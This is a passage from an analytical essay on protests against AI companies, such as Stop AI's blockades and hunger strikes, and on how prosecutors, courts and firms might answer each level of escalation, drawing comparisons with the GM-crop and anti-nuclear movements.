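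Two cases come closer. Kirchner was facing prosecution for blockades when, according to Hall, he said he had given up on nonviolence. But he and Hall were quarrelling about slogans and money, and although Stop AI says he assaulted Hall, there is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company. Reichstadter faced the same charges, spent time in jail and went back to hunger strikes and blocking doors.

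The other case is the Zizians. In 2019 police arrested four people from that circle who had blocked the way to a California retreat where a group with ties to AI safety research was meeting. The four accused the authorities of mistreatment. Prosecutors later charged one of them with the attempted murder of a landlord. Harsh treatment may have hardened the group, but the landlord had nothing to do with AI, and the group's beliefs were already extreme.

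The attacks that have happened did not require repression. If the prosecutors' account is right, neither leniency towards Stop AI nor longer sentences for blockaders would have prevented the attack on Altman's home.

This is much weaker evidence about what a crackdown would do, because police have arrested so few AI protesters. Suppose ten million people are gravely worried about AI and one in five million of them will attack someone, which gives two attackers. Suppose also that police have arrested 100 protesters and that arrest makes a person 1,000 times as likely to turn violent. The expected number of attackers among those 100 would still be only 0.02, leaving a 98% chance of finding no arrested protester among the attackers. The short record therefore can't show whether a crackdown would be dangerous or harmless.

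### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe also opposed a technology backed by rich companies and several governments. Its protests were often small, and no disaster had shown that the crops were dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, some countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in 1999 the union stopped approving new ones for several years.

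That success had little to do with outrage at the police. Mad cow disease had just destroyed trust in food regulators, newspapers emphasized the risks of GM crops, and campaigners had allies in government, particularly in Green parties. Some prosecutions of people who destroyed crops failed. In 2000 a Norwich jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they had cut down GM maize. The jury in the Kaufmyn trial was less sympathetic, although Kaufmyn had done far less damage.

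AI campaigners cannot easily copy the European victory over GM food. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM food, so supermarkets lost little by dropping it, whereas many people use AI every day and would notice if it vanished. A European country could also refuse a crop on its own, while a government that paused AI alone would worry about falling behind its rivals. In the United States, where campaigners were much less successful, farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year by 2018.

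The movement against nuclear power offers a closer test of repression, because some governments met it with force. Like AI campaigners, its members wanted to prevent a future catastrophe, and some had technical training. In 1977 French police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100 at a protest against the Superphénix reactor. Some activists later turned to sabotage. According to *Beyond Misuse*, the sociologist Dieter Rucht compared several countries and found that governments that opened a dialogue and made concessions early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed their opponents faced more radical ones. The governments that compromised may have had calmer opponents to begin with. Also, no AI protester has yet met the kind of force French police used in 1977.

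## What governments and AI companies can do as protest escalates

A district attorney or a company's head of security has to respond to one event at a time, often within hours. The steps below are ordered from the mildest protest to the most serious crime, but campaigners do not move through them in that order. Almost everyone who attends a rally goes no further, and the man charged with attacking Altman's home had no known arrest for protest.

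The table shows what each of the three views implies at each step. Few supporters of these views have written about every step, so several entries extend their arguments.

| Step | Firm enforcement | Restraint | Selective response | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful rally | Leave it alone | Leave it alone and keep no files on it | Leave it alone and answer the complaint | Strong evidence against harsh policing |
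| Hunger strike | Leave it alone and refuse the demand | Treat it as legitimate dissent | Offer a meeting | Weak evidence |
| Blockade or occupation | Prosecute every time | Cite people, then drop or settle the case | Impose a light penalty, then reply | Weak evidence and a judgement about rights |
| Breach of a court order | Jail | Narrow the order | Raise the penalty slowly and protect lawful protest | Weak evidence and a judgement about rights |
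| Threat | Investigate and prosecute | Investigate the person and leave the group alone | Investigate the person and protect the target | Sound arithmetic, few field studies |
| Attack | Prosecute | Prosecute | Prosecute and keep listening to lawful critics | A judgement that all three views share |

### Lawful critics

The advice to leave peaceful rallies alone has the strongest support of any in the table. The CREST review gives its top grade to the finding that repressive policing tends to increase violence, though it cautions against treating this as proof of causation. People also have a right to assemble, so the advice would stand even if the research were weaker.

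Governments can also give critics a forum for their arguments. Khan reported that by August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for countries to coordinate a slowdown. A legislative committee could invite some of these critics to testify, along with people who think a pause would be a mistake. The evidence that such forums prevent violence is weak, because it comes mainly from comparisons between countries that differed in many other ways. Hearings also do little good if the decision has obviously already been made.

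Companies can change specific terms without accepting all of a movement's demands. In early 2026, demonstrators protested against OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the US military. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that the company was back in talks with the Pentagon to add safeguards to the contract, because an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. The renewed talks can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone, since customers and employees may have objected too.

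OpenAI has treated some lawful critics differently. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its plan to change its corporate structure. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the nonprofits, Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

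Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Musk's possible role was a fair question in a lawsuit he had brought, but messages about a state bill are much harder to connect with the case. A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena has to pay lawyers and spend staff time responding, and outsiders may wonder whether their emails to the group will stay private. The subpoena is therefore repression as social scientists use the term, whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI could have answered Kwon's question by requesting only records of money from Musk, which would have burdened the groups far less.

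Stop AI's defense also subpoenaed Altman. Investigators from the public defender's office tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal before serving him onstage, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. His lawyers then persuaded a judge to quash the subpoena. Encode and the Midas Project could also object in court, but they had less money to do so. No study measures how subpoenas affect AI critics, so the case for restraint here is a judgement about fairness.

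### Hunger strikes

On the first day of his fast in September 2025, Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in Anthropic's lobby. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that he wanted a meeting and demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives, use its resources to halt the AI race through international negotiations, and have Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Anthropic could have granted the meeting and the explanation in an afternoon.

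Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the hunger strikes, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond, according to Morgan (2026). Their silence did them little harm because all the strikers stopped in time. It could do them great harm if a striker died. The deaths of ten hunger strikers in prison in 1981 brought the IRA's cause far more sympathy than its attacks had.

The best argument against meeting a hunger striker is that it encourages others to fast. If Amodei agrees to meet someone who has gone 30 days without food, someone else will fast to meet Altman, and some of those who follow will be ill or very young. A company could avoid this by having an executive answer critics at regular public sessions, so that nobody gains access by fasting. It could also reply in writing. Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop development if its competitors did the same, and the company could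 have said whether it would and how it would want to check that the others had stopped.

Supporters of firm enforcement don't object to a hunger strike that blocks nobody's way, though they would warn against rewarding pressure. City officials need to do little more than keep the sidewalk open and make sure medical help is available. Nobody has compared hunger strikes that companies answered with ones they ignored, so the advice to offer a meeting is based mostly on decency and caution.

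### Calling the police

OpenAI called 911 about the chained door in February 2025 even though its offices were closed and waiting until the protesters got cold would have disrupted little business. A chained exit can trap a cleaner or a guard if a fire starts, and a company can seldom be certain that a large building is empty. That is a reason to call even when the offices are closed, and the case is stronger on a working day.

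The riskiest way for a company to clear a blocked door is to send private guards. In September 2016, guards working for the Dakota Access oil pipeline in North Dakota used dogs against protesters, and video of the dogs spread across the country. People blame the company when its guards are rough, and critics who already call it reckless can use the footage against it. Guards can instead bring staff in through another entrance, record what happens, and leave arrests to the police. This advice draws on research about crowds and police, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

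Once officers arrive, they can warn people, cite and release them, or take them to jail. Research on crowds supports warning people first, then acting only against those blocking the door. The evidence for this approach is moderate at best and concerns violence more than repeat blockades.

### Charges, sentences and new laws

The prosecutor's choice of charge often matters more than the arrest. In September 2026 a court case against students who had occupied a university office in a pro-Palestinian protest ended without convictions. Palumbo-Liu (2026) reported in *Pro-Palestine Stanford Students Celebrate Dismissal of Harsh Charges* that they could have gone to prison for vandalism and "conspiracy to trespass". They had lived with that possibility for a long time. Supporters of firm enforcement can complain that the occupiers got away with it, while advocates of restraint can complain that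 the charges were themselves a punishment. An ordinary trespass charge might have given both sides less to complain about.

Prosecutors who charge a whole movement may also find it harder to convict the few people accused of violence. In June 2026 a Georgia judge threw out state charges against three people accused of trying to set fire to the office of a contractor for the Atlanta police training center. Two of the three still face federal charges, according to Abusaid (2026), *Georgia AG’s case against training center protesters ‘political,’ judge rules*. The ruling was the latest setback in the state attorney general's efforts to try dozens of the center's opponents.

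Research on deterrence is less useful to prosecutors for blockades than for burglary. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a longer sentence does. But blockaders wait for the police, so they are already almost certain to be caught. The authorities can change only how severe the penalty is and how soon it comes. Kaufmyn's trial began 16 months after the blockade, a delay that would let someone blockade repeatedly before hearing a verdict. A modest fine within two weeks might deter more people than a jail term two years later, although nobody has tested this on protesters.

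Kaufmyn's week in jail was unlikely to change her mind. She had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons and US policy in Central America (ynet, *הראשונה בעולם*, 2026), and on her way in she insisted she was "not the one that should be in jail" (Choiaqo, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). Democracy Now! then broadcast her warning about AI from San Francisco County Jail, a platform that a fine or community service would not have given her. The attention came partly from novelty, though, and later protesters who serve a week for blocking an AI company may get no airtime.

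Imprisoning organizers for years would keep them from joining blockades, as it may have done with Just Stop Oil, but the evidence that long sentences deter anyone else is weak. Even if the number of blockades fell, that would not show that several years in prison is a fair punishment for sitting in a doorway.

After the Dakota Access protests, several states raised the penalties for trespass at "critical infrastructure". Oklahoma's 2017 law makes it a felony to trespass at a listed site intending to impede its operations, punishable by a fine of at least $10,000, a year in prison or both. An organization that conspires with the trespassers can be fined ten times as much. In 2018, Louisiana added pipelines to a list of sites where unauthorized entry can bring up to five years in prison. Legislators who want to protect data centers could add them to lists like these. The Manhattan Institute's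 model act goes further, but it has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

Such laws could deter people from sitting in front of a data center's gates. They also narrow the gap between the penalties for a sit-in and for arson, which Lichbach's theory predicts will push a few people towards arson. Tests of earlier laws protecting clinics and laboratories gave conflicting results, so they don't strongly support either side. The stronger objection is to laws so broad that they also punish marchers who took a wrong turn and meant to obey the law.

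### Whether a jury should hear about extinction

A defendant who admits locking a door can still ask the jury to excuse it. California's standard instructions tell jurors to accept a necessity defense only if the defendant shows that all of these are more likely true than not:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid;
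- she believed that the act was necessary;
- a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could satisfy the third, fourth and sixth conditions fairly easily. The second was harder, because officers had offered her the sidewalk and she was free to lobby, march and vote. For the fifth, jurors had to accept that AI might soon kill everyone and that a chain on a closed office could help prevent it. Russell's testimony could bear on the first claim but hardly on the second. According to ynet, the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law.

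Judges usually decide first whether a defendant has enough evidence for the jury to consider a necessity defense, and courts disagree about whether protesters can use it. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court that covers California held that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law they have no objection to. State courts do not have to follow that ruling. In 2021, Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that a pastor who had blocked a railway to protest against coal and oil trains could put the defense to a jury.

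In Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, where Russell was also called as an expert, the judge limited his testimony. "He can testify to the risks I've found credible," she told Musk's lawyer, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. That suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the ruling doesn't settle what a criminal court should allow, but it does show how much depends on the individual judge.

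Supporters of firm enforcement have good reason to oppose the defense. If the protester's message has no bearing on whether a blockade is a crime, jurors should not spend days hearing about it. Gazetteer SF reported Kaufmyn's guess that her trial would take about ten days with the defense and less without it. An acquittal could also encourage more blockades. But a criminal trial is one of the few places where an official has to listen to a campaigner's whole case. A campaigner who loses after that has less reason to say that no institution would hear her.

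No study has examined whether protesters who argue necessity in court behave differently afterwards. Whether to allow the defence depends on how much one trusts juries to distinguish a frightening prediction from a sensible response to it, as the San Francisco jury seems to have done.

### Stay-away orders and the Reichstadter arrest

A stay-away order bars a defendant from a particular place while she awaits trial or as part of her sentence. It increases her legal risk without a new law, because returning to the place becomes an offense even if she only stands there.

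The penalties against Reichstadter rose step by step. He and other Stop AI members blocked OpenAI's doors on several occasions between October 2024 and February 2025, and prosecutors charged them with misdemeanors. A judge ordered him to keep away from OpenAI's premises. On December 3, 2025, two days before his trial was due to start, he announced online that he would go on protesting there. The police arrested him at the headquarters the next day for allegedly violating the order, KQED reported. On December 5 he was still in the county jail, held without bond, and the court had moved the trial to the end of January.

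He was therefore in custody before any jury had considered the original charges. By June 2026 he had been released, and he spoke on the steps of City Hall at the start of Kaufmyn's trial. That November, police arrested him again, this time for allegedly blocking Anthropic's doors.

The order did not necessarily move him from one company to another. He had already fasted outside Anthropic three months before the December arrest, and the November protest followed the company's stock market listing. He was also unusually hard to deter. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks to press a Florida mayor on climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, Morgan reported. An order that failed with him might still work on someone with a job to lose.

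The best argument for firm enforcement here is that if courts ignore open defiance, people can treat every later order as optional. This argument is more about the courts' authority than about deterrence. But an order can cover too much. Kaufmyn has to stay 20 yards from the building, so she could go back to jail for standing with a sign on the sidewalk that officers once offered her.

A judge could forbid a defendant from touching, blocking or approaching OpenAI's doors but still allow her on the public sidewalk. That would protect staff almost as well as banning her from the area, and it would keep a lawful form of protest available to the people most likely to choose an unlawful one. Police would find the order harder to enforce, because they would have to judge whether she was too close to the doors, not just whether she was there. This advice rests on a judgement about rights. The substitution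 argument gives it some support, but no study of protesters under such orders does.

A company can ask a civil court for something similar, or sue protesters for its losses, which can destroy an organization. In 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million to the company behind the Dakota Access pipeline, and the judge later cut the award roughly in half. Suing Stop AI would recover almost nothing, because the group has few assets, and OpenAI itself would be punishing a retired teacher. An injunction that only keeps the doors clear carries less risk to the company's reputation.

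### Threats and attacks

Threats and blockades need different responses, even when the same person is behind both. American law protects angry and exaggerated speech but not true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A post saying that AI executives deserve prison is protected, but a message telling a named engineer when to expect a visit probably isn't.

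Police and companies do best to start by protecting the person named in a threat. They can warn her, guard her, and check whether the person who made the threat has a weapon or has been watching her. In California, police, relatives, employers and some others can also ask a judge for a gun violence restraining order, which temporarily takes away a person's firearms without requiring an arrest. That suits a case like Kirchner's, in which colleagues feared that a distressed man might get a weapon but had no specific threat to report.

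Stop AI's own members warned police about Kirchner. A company can encourage organizers to give such warnings by giving them the phone number of one person on its security team and promising to pass on only what concerns the threat. This is the only example of such a warning in the AI movement, so the advice rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

All three views support full prosecution after an attack, but prosecutors still have to choose the charge. In April a lawyer for the man accused of attacking Altman's home called the attempted murder case "clearly overcharged" and pointed out that nobody was hurt, Bloomberg reported. The defendant pleaded not guilty in May, according to the Associated Press. Whether he meant to kill is for a court to decide. Neither his beliefs about AI nor restraint towards protesters is a reason to treat him more harshly or more leniently than someone who did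 the same thing over a debt.

After an attack, officials and executives usually have to comment within hours, before they know the motive. Some people online immediately blamed "AI doomers" for the April attacks, although Fortune pointed out that a much broader dislike of AI had been growing for years. A careful statement would condemn the violence, say what is known about the accused, describe him as charged, and mention that the groups he had contacted also condemned the attack. It would not announce a crackdown on protest or a new concession to protesters, because either would give one attacker influence over policy that thousands of lawful campaigners had failed to get. If a safety bill was already before the legislature, lawmakers should keep to its timetable, since dropping it would also let the attacker decide policy. Evidence from Israel and elsewhere suggests that sudden gestures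 can encourage violence, but those conflicts were so different that this advice rests mostly on common sense.

### Three responses to the Washington occupation

Students' two-hour occupation of a Washington lobby in August 2026 is a mild example of the middle steps. Nobody reported violence, and most of the group avoided arrest, perhaps by leaving when officers told them to. According to the police report, as Wilkins describes it, officers split the 13 people they arrested among three stations for processing. If prosecutors could prove unlawful entry, the offense would be punishable by up to 180 days in jail in the District of Columbia, where federal prosecutors decide whether to pursue it.

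Under **firm enforcement**, prosecutors would charge all 13 and try to convict them. A supporter who thinks like Jenkins would ask for the usual penalty for a first offense, probably without jail. Fortgang would also look at Sunrise and QuitGPT, which organized the occupation. His felony clause would be hard to apply, since the banner and signs targeted a company and senators, and a lobby sit-in does not obviously frighten the public. Penalties might work better here than on Kaufmyn because students have careers ahead of them, but for the same reason the penalties might also frighten classmates away from lawful rallies.

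Under a policy of restraint, officers would still clear the lobby, since the building had other tenants and the owner was entitled to have it back. Prosecutors would then drop or reduce the charges. Washington lets people arrested for some minor offenses pay a small sum to avoid a conviction, and a charge of blocking an entrance might have qualified. Gupta had complained that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college. A criminal record would make finding work harder for 13 students, for a protest that caused two hours of inconvenience. An opponent would answer that the students chose the risk, and that such a small payment would not deter another lobby protest.

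**Selective response.** The students would get a small penalty, and someone would also answer their complaints about jobs, water and money in politics. Institutions can act on these complaints, unlike Stop AI's demand for a ban. A congressional committee could hold a hearing on how much water data centers use. OpenAI could publish what it spends on lobbying and elections, which would at least let people check the claim on the sign that read "OpenAI bought my Senator". It could also easily have sent an employee downstairs to take a letter. These steps would be more credible as part of a process already under way than if they were announced the morning after the arrests.

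All three views support having the police remove the students, and none requires any mention of terrorism. They differ on whether 13 people should end up with a record and whether anyone should reply to them. Existing research doesn't show which response would lead to fewer occupations. Sunrise and QuitGPT held actions under one slogan in more than 20 states that month, so researchers could compare places where police made arrests with similar places where they did not, and count how many people came to the next lawful rally and the next sit-in.
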